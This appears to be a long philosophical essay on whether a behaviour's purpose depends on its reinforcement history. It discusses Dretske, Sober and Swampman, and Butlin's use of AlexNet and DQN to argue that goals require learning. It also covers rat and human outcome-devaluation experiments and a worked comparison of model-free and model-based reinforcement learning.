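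In Dretske's full account, the desire also helps to cause the movement. Reward connects pressing to a combination of hunger and the sight of the light, so a rat that has just eaten will not press the lever. Dretske therefore already concedes much of premise 2. The rat's reinforcement history may explain why hunger and the light together make it press, but that history does not include whether the rat is hungry this morning.

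The rat that became ill after eating pellets overnight is a harder case. It may be hungry, the light is on, and the link that earlier pellets built may be undamaged, so it presses. Dretske could say that it is still pressing for pellets, since the history behind the link has not changed, but then he would be explaining the press by a desire for something the rat refuses to eat. Or he could say that the rat no longer desires pellets, because they would no longer reinforce anything it does. That seems the better answer, but it makes the purpose of the press depend on what the rat wants now, as premise 2 implies.

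### Sober's classroom

Dretske gave learning this role but denied it to evolution. His reason came from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who imagined a classroom in which every child reads at the third-grade level because the school admitted only children who did. The admissions policy explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but not why any particular child does. To explain that, we would have to ask about the child's parents and teachers. Sober argued that natural selection can likewise explain why a population consists of animals with a certain trait, but not why a particular animal has it.

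Some moths dive when they hear the cries of a hunting bat. Bats ate many of the moths that did not, which is why the moths alive now are mostly divers. But Dretske thought that a particular moth dives because its genes built its nervous system that way. The link between its inner state and the dive would have formed whether or not the sound had anything to do with bats during the moth's own life, so what the state indicates did not help to build the link. The bird is different because learning changed the same individual. At first C did not make it peck, but later C did because C went with pellets in that bird's own experience.

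Philosophers still disagree about Sober's argument. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, notes that Denis Walsh and Joel Pust strengthened it, but adds that if it were sound, what selection can explain would surprisingly depend on metaphysical questions about origins, such as whether this moth could have had different parents. If it could not, then without its ancestors there would have been a different moth, so selection among them never made the difference between this moth's diving and not diving. Karen Neander objected that selection is cumulative. When it spreads one useful change through a population, a further change that builds on the first becomes more likely, so selection helps to produce traits as well as preserve them. If critics like Neander are right, Dretske loses his reason for excluding the moth, but he could still be right about the bird.

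A version of Sober's point also applies to Skinner's comparison of reward with natural selection. If reward only selects among responses, it explains why pressing makes up so much of the rat's behavior, but not why the rat made this particular press. Dretske avoids the problem because, on his account, reward changes something lasting in the rat that then produces each press.

### What the bird's history explains today

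Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, summarises a complaint that many critics made about Dretske's account. They accepted that he had explained why a type of inner state causes one type of movement and not another, but they wanted to know how the content of the state helps to cause each particular movement. When the bird pecks this morning, the pellet triggers C and C moves the beak. The training seems to play no more part in that process than the electrician does when the heater comes on. Figdor thinks the account can be rescued by extending to beliefs the view Dretske already held about how behaviour relates to the physical events that make it up.

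Dretske can also answer that "Why did the bird peck?" often means "Why did it peck instead of flying off?" The structuring cause is the right answer to that question, and it is as relevant today as it was just after training. This reply is good but incomplete. A link can survive because the bird has eaten pellets every day since training, or only because nothing has undone it. The link formed the same way in both cases, but the bird's present reasons for pecking might differ.

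Ludwig thinks that C acquires its content too late to explain even the link between C and pecking. On Dretske's account, C represents pellets only once it causes pecking because of what it indicated. C came to cause pecking because it indicated pellets during training, before it represented anything, so its content cannot be the reason. At a meeting in 1991, Dretske replied that mentioning the content still helps because it points us to the feature that did the causing. Ludwig asked why we do not simply mention the feature in that case.

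The reply is more reasonable than Ludwig allows. A doctor who calls a mark on someone's arm a burn tells us that heat caused it, although the mark's being a burn did not cause anything. Labels that identify a cause are common and useful. But we can't learn from the label whether the mark hurts today. If attributing a belief to the bird works in the same way, it explains only an origin, which is less than Dretske wanted.

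Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, take a similar objection further. They argue that Dretske has to distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive, and that even these meanings are not the real structuring causes. They consider the information that C carried about pellets a better candidate, but they reject it too, in favour of facts about what occurred together. For the bird, the relevant fact would be that C and a red pellet were both present when pecking was rewarded. If C had coincided with pellets on those occasions by luck, with no reliable connection between them, the bird would have formed the same link. This seems right, since a pellet can strengthen only what was going on when the bird got it. It also brings Dretske's theory closer to Skinner's, because a list of what occurred together and what followed is very nearly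 a reinforcement history.

Ludwig also objects that after training, the same belief can lead to different actions, depending on what else the agent believes and wants. Someone who believes you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or start planning your downfall. Dretske's account explains why C causes the movement that learning attached to it, but if C later causes a different movement, C's content does not explain it. Ludwig considers revising the account so that learning gives C a role among the animal's other states instead of attaching it to one movement. But reward would then have to do much more than strengthen whatever had just happened, and he doubts that anyone can explain how.

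For example, the pianist's belief that her mother is in the next room may make her play on, play more quietly, or shut the door, and she may never have done any of these in that situation before. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is a poor model of this kind of human thought, though they think it identifies a kind of representation useful in studying animals. Dretske's account works best for an animal that makes the same movement whenever it is in the same state, but a stimulus-response account does equally well in that case.

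### Why learning and not design

Butlin reports another criticism, from Dennett, who asked why learning has to create the connection between surroundings, inner state and behaviour when evolution or a designer could create the same one. If one rat learned to press when the light is on and another was bred to have the same link from birth, Dretske would attribute a belief about the light only to the first.

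One reason to require learning is that we would otherwise have to count too many things as agents. A thermostat has an inner state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something in it must keep track of the season, but we would not say that thought governs its colour. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying. He suggests adding that an agent should have some independence from whatever its designers or ancestors built into it, then grants Dretske the point to discuss something else. Sober's argument gives Dretske a further answer, but it concerns what explains the link. Dennett could accept it and still ask why the breeder's rat, which uses the light in exactly the same way, is not guided by a belief.

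Dretske had another reason for caring about learning, which Richardson explains using bacteria from northern seas. Their magnetic sensors guide them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into deeper water, away from the surface oxygen that would kill them. A magnet held nearby can lure them to the surface. It is hard to say whether the sensor has then misrepresented where the oxygen is or correctly detected a magnetic field. Some animals, however, can learn new signs of the same danger, such as bright light or a smell. The signs that trigger such an animal's escape keep changing while the danger stays the same, so it seems natural to say that its inner state is about the danger and not about any of the signs.

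This is a good argument that the *ability* to learn matters. Bennett relied on something similar when he asked whether an animal that seems to flee leopards would respond to new evidence of them. But an ability is something an animal has now, so the argument gives us no reason to care whether the animal learned its present links. The breeder's rat may be just as good at learning new ones.

### Goals that need a past

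Butlin defends a stronger connection between history and goals than the one in premise 2. He argues that an entity must have a history of learning or selection of a certain kind to have a goal at all. He takes his main examples from machine learning because he thinks they show that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

AlexNet is a computer program from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training, it gave each category a probability for each picture, and the training procedure then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely. Some pattern of activity inside the program might accompany pictures of pandas, and training would have led that pattern to produce the answer "panda" because it accompanied those pictures. This meets everything Dretske required of the bird, but AlexNet does not seem to be trying to do anything.

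Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, without being told the right moves. Its moves changed what appeared on the screen next, so a move that scored nothing could still be the only way to reach a position where it could score. Its learning procedure passed credit back from the points to the move that had made them possible, and then to the move before that. Butlin proposes that a system has goals only if it learned to act as it does through a process that is sensitive to these later effects and tends to increase reward over a whole episode. A heart has a function because selection preserved it for what it does, but it has no goals because no such learning shaped its beating.

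Skinner's rat seems to meet this condition, though only barely, because after pressing the lever it still has to go to the tray for its food. The case of the bird that eats whatever it pecks is less clear, because the bird's reward comes at once. Butlin excludes programs that only choose among options with immediate rewards in a situation that never changes, so pecking at pellets alone may not show that the bird has goals. He leaves it to others to test his proposal on animals.

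Suppose engineers record what a game-playing program does in every situation and train a second program to copy it, in the way AlexNet was trained. Butlin accepts that the copy has no goals, even though it makes the same moves, because its learning was never sensitive to where the moves led. He also denies that a program has goals if it can only plan using a model its programmer supplied, since it has not learned. But he holds that the original program would keep its goals if engineers stopped it from learning any more. He prefers to judge programs by how they learned rather than by how they reason when they act, because AlexNet and DQN produce their outputs for very different reasons even though neither does much reasoning at that moment.

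If the game changed so that the old winning moves lost points, the program that had stopped learning would keep making them. Butlin could say that it is failing at the goal its training gave it. This is a sensible use of "goal", but it describes a standard for judging the program's moves, and premise 1 is about something else. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. So he could be right about what it takes to be an agent even if the rat's history doesn't determine what it is pressing for this morning.

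### The rat with no past

The thesis that goals need a history applies most directly to the imaginary duplicate of the trained rat, which formed by accident a minute ago. The case adapts a story Davidson published in 1987, part of which appears in the Language Log post *Retraction Watch*. In the story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and seems to recognise Davidson's friends.

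Davidson denied that Swampman recognises anyone or has any thoughts. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) compares this with Millikan's own 1984 view that such a being would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. Davidson's reason was that the copy has never met anyone, so it has nobody to recognise, while Millikan's was that it has the wrong evolutionary history. Butlin agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. On any of these grounds, the duplicate rat is not pressing in order to get food.

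The difficulty, which Skinner also faced, is that a duplicate of the trained rat will behave just as the rat will, even though it lacks the rat's history of reinforcement. So on Taylor's and Bennett's accounts, if the trained rat is pressing the lever for food, the duplicate is too.

Ludwig asks us to suppose that someone, perhaps you, has existed for exactly five minutes. If you discovered this about yourself just after opening a window, you would still say that you opened it because you wanted fresh air. A defender of the historical view could say that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Ludwig replies that how easily we understand the story is some evidence that reasons do not need a history.

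We can imagine a duplicate of a trained rat that has the same beliefs and goals but no history of training. This is not very strong evidence that beliefs and goals don't depend on history. People could once easily imagine water that was not made of hydrogen and oxygen, though such water is impossible. Perhaps beliefs and goals likewise turn out to depend on history. But chemists identified water with its composition because the composition explains how water behaves. The trained rat and its duplicate behave the same way, so the rat's history cannot explain a difference in their behaviour.

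The history does explain why the trained rat's brain suits a box in which levers deliver food, whereas the duplicate's brain suits that box by an enormous coincidence. In a related example, Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. He thought the copy's fuel gauge would not represent the fuel, because nothing had given it that job. Many people would agree about the gauge, but a gauge has a job only because somebody uses it or made it for a purpose, and we do not usually think a rat needs anyone else's purposes to want food.

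Defenders of the historical view also have to say when the duplicate starts to have a goal. Butlin thinks artificial systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. But the duplicate was already pressing as reliably as a fully trained rat, so its first few pellets add almost nothing to its tendency to press. At most they keep that tendency from fading. If that is enough to give it a goal, the duplicate acquires one within minutes, although hardly anything about it has changed. If not, it could press levers and eat pellets for the rest of its life without ever pressing to get food.

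Dretske's definition of desire makes his verdict on the duplicate even more awkward. He defines a pure desire for food as a tendency for food to build new links. The duplicate has the trained rat's brain and therefore the same tendency, so by this definition it wants food as soon as it exists. It walks straight to the lever that delivers food and presses it, yet Dretske would have to say that no belief about the lever explains why.

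## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit

According to premise 3, agents with the same history of reward for an action can take that action for different purposes. So far the main support for this premise has been an imaginary pair of rats, one healthy and one that pellets had made ill. Since about 1980, psychologists have tested versions of this case with real animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing to it, and then count how often it presses the lever.

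### Belief and desire in a rat

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard for explaining an animal's action by what the animal thinks and wants. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995), a reply to critics, restated the standard as a requirement for experimental evidence that the action comes from a rational interaction between a desire and an "instrumental belief", a belief about what the action produces. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these two requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A rat meets the first if it presses a lever because it has learned that pressing produces pellets, and the second if it presses because it wants pellets now.

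Each criterion can be tested. If the rat's pressing depends on knowing what pressing does, the rat should press less once pressing no longer produces pellets. If it depends on wanting pellets, the rat should press less once it no longer wants them. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both changes, which is roughly premise 1 stated as a laboratory test.

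Dickinson's later definition, which *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes, refers to a representation of the causal link between action and outcome and a representation of the outcome's current value. *GOALIATH* objects that definitions of this kind include unnecessary theory. That may be true, but the tests don't depend on that theory. Someone who would rather say that a rat "registers" what the lever does, as Bennett would, can run the same experiments and count lever presses in the same way.

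### Spoiling the food

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design for outcome devaluation. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without making it press the lever, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. After a few rounds of this, the rat stops eating the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections but on separate days, so these rats are sick just as often but still like the pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns all the rats to the lever and counts their presses without giving them any food. A milder method replaces the injections by letting the rat eat its fill of pellets just before the test.

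The test has to take place without food because food would make the two kinds of pressing look alike. Suppose the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, as Thorndike thought. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would press, get a disgusting pellet, and press less afterward because pressing had been punished. A rat that pressed in order to get pellets would also press less. With the dispenser off, the rats can't learn anything new about pellets by pressing, so any difference between the groups must come from what they had learned before. The simple rule for response strength predicts that the two groups will press equally.

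Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reported two experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for food pellets. According to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006), the rats earned 50 pellets for their first 50 presses, then another 50 at an average of one for every nine presses, or about 500 presses in all. Some of the rats then learned to avoid the pellets. When tested without food, these rats pressed less than the controls. The pellets had therefore done more than strengthen a link between the lever and the press. The rats had learned that pressing produced pellets, and how much they pressed depended on how much they now valued the pellets.

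### A hundred presses and five hundred

Christopher Adams had run a similar experiment a year earlier and found no such effect. His rats had trained for five days, mostly on a schedule that delivered pellets about once a minute at most, and the ones with an aversion to them pressed as much as the others. The amount or kind of training seemed to matter.

In a study published in 1982, Adams trained rats to press a lever for pellets, one per press, and stopped after each rat had earned either 100 or 500. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In a test without food, the averse rats in the 100-pellet group pressed significantly less than their controls, but those in the 500-pellet group pressed about as much as theirs. When Adams turned the dispenser back on, the averse rats in both groups pressed less than their controls. So the averse rats in the 500-pellet group did dislike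 the pellets, even though they had kept pressing in the test without food.

Psychologists call this persistence a habit, and it makes a reinforcement history easy to misread. In Adams's experiment, the pressing of the rat with 500 rewarded presses no longer depended on wanting food. Yet someone who had only the two rats' reinforcement records would probably be more confident that this rat was pressing for food.

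Repetition is not the whole explanation. Adams had other rats make about 500 presses for only 100 pellets. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in rats that did this over two days, but not in rats that did it over ten. Another comparison bears directly on premise 3. One group earned 50 pellets at one per press and then 50 more at an average of one per ten presses. A second group did the same, but between the two stages it had nine sessions of free pellets with the lever withdrawn. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the first group, although pressing had earned both groups the same number of pellets at the same rates. An opponent could point out that the second group's presses were also more spread out in time, which Adams had shown to matter.

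The reinforcement schedule also affects whether rats press less after the food is devalued. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets food after some number of presses, so pressing faster brings food sooner. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster hardly helps. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the two schedules, adding groups matched on either the chance that a press would produce food or the time between rewards. After devaluation, rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less, but rats trained on interval schedules did not.

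Bouton and his colleagues found that extensive training does not always produce a habit. Their rats could earn pellets only while a tone was on, and they were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats with free access to a lever can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The rats trained with the tone had earned food in only about half of the tones. When pressing earned food in every tone, a habit did form, although the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the food is fully predictable. This explanation cannot be complete, because when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not every appearance of the lever brought food.

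He also reviews evidence that habits are reversible. An unexpected reward or a move to a different box can make pressing depend on the value of the food again. If that is right, a rat might press out of habit in one box and for the food in another on the same afternoon.

### Two actions and two foods

In Adams's 1982 experiment, the briefly trained rats that had been made averse to the pellets may have pressed the lever less because the chamber reminded them of being sick. Adams gave the rats pellets before their injections in the same chambers where they had pressed the lever, and his control rats got harmless saline, so they had no illness to associate with the chamber.

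Training rats on two actions that earn different foods allows a better comparison. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe a classic study of this kind. After long training, the experimenters paired one food with a toxin. When tested without food, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned the food paired with the toxin. A general dislike of the box or queasiness would have reduced both actions, so the rats must have kept track of which action produced which food.

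These rats had also trained for a long time, so by Adams's findings they should have been acting out of habit. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla compared a moderately trained action with an extensively trained one in the same animals and found that devaluation reduced both equally. Three years later, they reported that long training had made rats more sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson and his colleagues attributed the difference to what the rat experiences during training. A rat with one lever eventually presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. A rat that switches between two actions keeps finding out that each food comes only with its own action.

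This explanation is plausible, but having two actions does not guarantee that a rat stays goal-directed. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever after one signal and another lever after a different signal. Rats with an aversion to the pellets still chose the correct lever for each signal, and they pressed as much as rats without the aversion. These presses look like habits in a stronger sense than Adams's, because the experiment also showed that the signals controlled them.

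The same training can also affect individual animals differently. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol pressed less if they drank alcohol before a test, even after at least 100 sessions. But between the 50-session test and the later one, some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation and others became less sensitive.

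### When acting prevents the food

Devaluation alone can't establish that an animal is acting to get something; a test of the belief criterion is needed too. Smith and Graybiel (2014) note in *Investigating habits* that Pavlovian responses also tend to change when the food changes in value. If fish had made Pavlov's dog sick, the dog might well have salivated less at a bell that announced fish, even though it had never salivated to get fish.

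One such test, contingency degradation, weakens the connection between the action and its outcome, for instance by making pellets arrive just as often when the rat does nothing. An omission schedule goes further by delivering food only if the animal withholds the action. In 1998, Dickinson and three colleagues trained rats on two levers, each of which earned pellets. They then added a sugar solution that arrived free about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less than the other, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both at similar rates.

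Going to the food tray differs from pressing a lever, though it looks at least as purposeful. A trained rat hurries to the tray when it hears the magazine, and food has followed that movement nearly every time. But the sound would bring the rat to the tray even if approaching did nothing to produce the food, and nobody can tell the difference in an ordinary box. Wayne Hershberger separated the effect of the signal from the effect of the consequence by making a food bowl retreat when a chick walked towards it and come closer when the chick walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl.

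Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. They then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer came before food. Once the bird had stopped, food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that understood the effect of its pecks would not have started again, because it was getting food by not pecking.

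This example comes from one bird, although Heyes and Dickinson say that the cycle can often continue indefinitely. It illustrates why approaching a tray can fail the belief criterion when pressing a lever meets it. The animal approaches the tray or the signal because it predicts food, and the effect of the animal's own movement has little influence. A briefly trained rat's pressing does depend on the effect of pressing. Food has reliably followed the movement in both cases, so it is hard to see how Skinner's account of purpose would explain the difference.

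### Tasting the food again

Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues found that a rat that has just eaten its fill often does not press less for pellets straight away. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes work in which a change in hunger did not affect lever pressing until the rat had eaten the pellets in its new state. Similarly, Heyes and Dickinson report that rats trained while hungry did not adjust their pressing for a sugar solution when they became thirsty, unless they had already tried the solution and the pellets while thirsty.

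Illness can also lower the value of a reward. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for a sugar solution in a single session and made them sick immediately afterwards. Some of the rats tasted the solution again before the test, and only those rats pressed less. The illness had changed how the solution would taste, but the rats had to taste it again to learn this, a process Balleine and Dickinson called incentive learning.

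If the imaginary rat that fell ill overnight has not come across pellets since, it may well still be pressing for them in the morning, and will be unpleasantly surprised when it gets one. A person can likewise order a favourite dish without knowing that he has gone off it. So to work out what a rat is pressing for, we need to know its record of rewarded presses, its present hunger, and what it has learned about the food while in that state.

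Rescorla got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single bout of illness paired with one food, they performed the action that earned it less often, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues think the distance between the action and the food explains the disagreement. In their earlier experiments, the rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the tray, and illness immediately reduced pushing but not pressing. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing was the last thing the rat did before going to the tray.

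In 2005, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half became sick straight after the session and half six hours later, too late to put them off the solution. The next day, the first group did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats became sick straight after the session, and half of them then tasted the solution again. Tasting it reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process influences what a rat does close to the food, while the value it has learned from experience to place on the food controls what it does earlier in the sequence. Two actions that led to the same reward can therefore depend on it in different ways, even within one short sequence.

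### Is the illness part of the history?

The reply that a rat's illness is part of its history applies to real devaluation experiments as well as to the imaginary pair. These experiments cannot refute it, because experimenters make the groups differ by giving them different experiences.

The rat pressed a lever and got a good pellet, and in a separate episode it ate a pellet and felt sick. Pressing was never followed by sickness or by a pellet that tasted bad. Skinner's account explains pressing by its past consequences, which had all been good. Yet the rat presses less the next time it sees the lever, even with no pellet in the box to remind it. The only thing the two episodes have in common is the pellet, so something in the rat must connect the lever to pellets, and pellets to how the rat now regards them.

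A behaviourist could add a rule that an action weakens when its usual consequence later leads to something bad. This would predict the result, but it requires something in the rat that links the action to the later harm, which is very nearly what Heyes and Dickinson meant by a belief and a desire. The rule also doesn't always hold, since Adams's 500-pellet rats went through both the training and the later devaluation, but their lever pressing did not weaken.

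Hull's faint rehearsals of eating might link the lever to the illness. The lever could set off slight chewing movements, and after the illness these might make the rat feel sick and discourage it from pressing. To explain the two-action experiments, the rehearsal would have to differ from one food to another, and even then it would not amount to wanting the food. Eder and Dignath describe rats that had learned that a signal meant a certain food. The signal made them work harder at the action that produced that food. It still did so after illness had put them off the food, even though they now worked less for it overall. A signal can apparently bring a food to mind and prompt the matching action without making the food the goal.

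Ramnerö and Törneke (2014), in *On Having a Goal*, offer behaviourists another possible explanation, at least for people. They start from behaviour that follows verbal rules, and add the ability to respond to relations between things without being directly taught those relations. This ability could let people combine two separate experiences, which the rats did without language. It might explain why someone who hears that a coin has become worthless stops collecting it.

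Brain damage raises a further difficulty for the reply. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to a region involved in taste learned to press levers and pull chains as well as other rats. Feeding them their fill of one food reduced their work for it less than usual, but only when no food was delivered during the test. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross produced the opposite effect by temporarily shutting down part of the frontal cortex in rats whose pressing had become habitual. Their pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. Two rats could therefore have had identical rewards, meals and illnesses before the test and still differ in whether they were pressing for food. A behaviourist could include the surgery and the drug in the history, but neither is a reward or a punishment.

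### Looking for habits in people

The switch from goal-directed action to habit has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues had 31 volunteers press keys for two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

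de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to get more habitual behaviour from more training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, so that there was no longer any point in pressing the pedal on that side. The others used a loud noise, a task that measures slips of action, and, in two cases, Tricomi's own procedure.

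These failures make it risky to assume that a person's well-practised action is a habit. A long record of reward doesn't show whether the person is still acting for the reward. The failures don't overturn the rat experiments, and because training in these studies lasted a few days at most, they are weak evidence about the habits of someone who has played the piano for thirty years.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of longer training. Most of their volunteers hardly changed their pressing after filling up on a snack, however long they had trained, and the teams inferred that the task creates habits within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these volunteers still wanted the snack. The volunteers didn't have to eat it during the test, so they could have been saving it for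 later, trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing because they were bored.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told 107 students that one of the two pictures would now cost them money. Both training groups sharply reduced their pressing for it. A statistical analysis classified 71 students as clearly adjusting their pressing and 36 as adjusting it less, and the students with more training were more likely to be among those who clearly adjusted. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant. The researchers then reanalyzed the data from the two snack studies and similarly found that the less a person's liking for the snack had fallen, the less their pressing had changed.

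The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32 where 1 is a perfect match, so a weak devaluation may not account for everyone who kept pressing. The reanalysis was also unplanned. Still, Eder and Dignath had found a similar result with lemonade. A signal for one flavour made people work harder for it, but the signal lost this effect when the experimenters had made that lemonade taste foul and people had to drink what they earned straight away. When people could take the lemonade away in bottles instead, the effect returned in the second half of the test.

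A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. If someone cuts back only on the action whose outcome they no longer want, before that action has brought them anything bad, they were very probably doing it for that outcome. If they carry on, it may be a habit, but they may also still want the outcome or be after something else. Balleine and Dezfouli add that an agent may be confused, forgetful, or unable to connect what it knows with what it wants. Adams's 500-pellet rats are better evidence of habit than most of the human cases, because they did press less once pressing earned pellets again, which shows that the devaluation had worked.

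A habit can also serve a purpose that these tests don't measure. Eder and Dignath imagine a man who takes a beer from the fridge when he gets home, without being thirsty or caring much how it tastes. He reaches for the can out of habit, but he may be having a beer to enjoy his evening. Devaluation tests show whether an action depends on the value of its immediate result. The man might keep taking a beer after the drink itself was devalued, but stop if it no longer helped him enjoy his evening.

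The best evidence of habits in humans comes from experiments that limit response time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers fell back on old responses when they had to answer very quickly, but responded according to their current goals when they had longer to prepare. Their history of reward was the same in both cases, and only the preparation time differed.

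## How stored values and planning can produce the same action

One explanation for the effect of time pressure on people's choices is that the brain can choose an action in two ways. It can look up how much reward the action has brought so far, which is quick, or work out what the action will lead to, which takes longer. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to learn good behaviour from rewards, have written programs that use each method. We know exactly what these programs store, so we can give two simulated rats, one running each kind of program, the same rewards for the same lever presses and see what each rat's next press depends on.

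The programs share a basic structure, which Khamassi and Humphries (2012) describe in a review of how rats learn and navigate. The agent is in some state, takes one of the available actions, and ends up in another state, perhaps with a reward, which is just a number. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, uses coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it is a step towards the drink.

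### Learning from prediction errors

A model-free agent stores one number, Q, for each action in each state. Q estimates how much reward will eventually follow. After each action, the agent calculates a prediction error:

prediction error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the rat, s is being in the box with the lever in reach, and a is pressing the lever. Q(s, a) is the value the rat has stored so far for pressing, and R is any immediate reward. The next state, s′, is the moment after the magazine sounds, and a′ is the rat's next action, going to the tray, which has the stored value Q(s′, a′). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it is one step further away. The agent then changes Q(s, a) by a fixed fraction, α, of the error.

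The rule uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one, without waiting for the final result. Haas explains this with a weather forecast. Suppose on Monday you give Saturday a 90 per cent chance of rain, and on Tuesday you give it only 60. You can already conclude that Monday's forecast was too high. Similarly, the rat can revise the value of pressing as soon as it hears the magazine, before it has eaten.

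Skinner's rats had learned to go to the tray before they first pressed a working lever, so let the value of going to the tray start at 1. Let γ be 1, α be 0.2, and the value of pressing start at 0. The first press brings no food directly, so R is 0, but it leads to a state worth 1. The error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of pressing rises to 0.2. The next four presses raise it to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67, the same figures as under the simple rule for response strength. Without the tray training, both values would start at 0. After five presses, the value of going to the tray would be 0.67 but the value of pressing only 0.26, because value spreads back from the food one step at a time.

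Psychologists take this rule seriously partly because of a discovery in the 1990s. Haas reports that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the prediction error.

### The same five presses for a planner

A model-based agent, or planner, learns what leads to what. This knowledge is its "model" of the world. When it has to choose, it predicts the outcome of each action and consults what that outcome is worth to it now. For a single lever:

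value of pressing = probability that pressing brings a pellet × present worth of a pellet

This is close to Tolman's idea that a rat learns what its action produces. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that this idea predicts a rat will pass both tests of goal-directed action. Each test changes one of the two numbers in the product.

The planner also gets five rewarded presses. For simplicity, we assume that its estimate of the probability that a press delivers a pellet starts at 0. Each reward closes the same fraction, 0.2, of the remaining gap to 1, so after five presses the estimate is 0.67. A pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, so pressing is worth 0.67. The two agents have the same history and the same value for pressing, so they will press equally readily.

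Then, away from the lever, the food becomes worthless to both of them, and we switch off the dispenser.

| | Stored-value agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| After five rewarded presses | 0.67 | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 |
| After the food becomes worthless, before any press | 0.67 | 0.67 × 0 = 0 |
| After one press without food | 0.54 | 0 |
| After five presses without food | 0.22 | 0 |

The stored-value agent cannot take the change in the food into account, because the value it stores for pressing does not refer to food. If the dispenser were still on, the value of pressing would rise at first, to 0.74, since the sound of the magazine would still lead to a tray that the agent values at 1. The value of pressing would fall only after the agent had eaten some bad pellets and the value of the tray had fallen.

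The planner has an advantage only once it has learned that the food is worthless, and real rats sometimes have to taste the food again to learn this. A stored-value agent can also look like a planner when the change is familiar. If its states include being full, and it has often pressed when full for little reward, it will have a separate, low value for pressing in that state. Making the rat ill after it eats the pellets is a cleaner test because the rat has never pressed for food that disgusts it.

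The value a planner assigns to an action can also go up. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. Later the experimenters deprived them of salt and tested them without giving any liquid. The rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more than those that had earned water. They hadn't needed salt when they learned to press, so a value stored then could hardly explain the difference. They must have learned something about what the lever delivered beyond how good it was.

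### Whether both agents press for food

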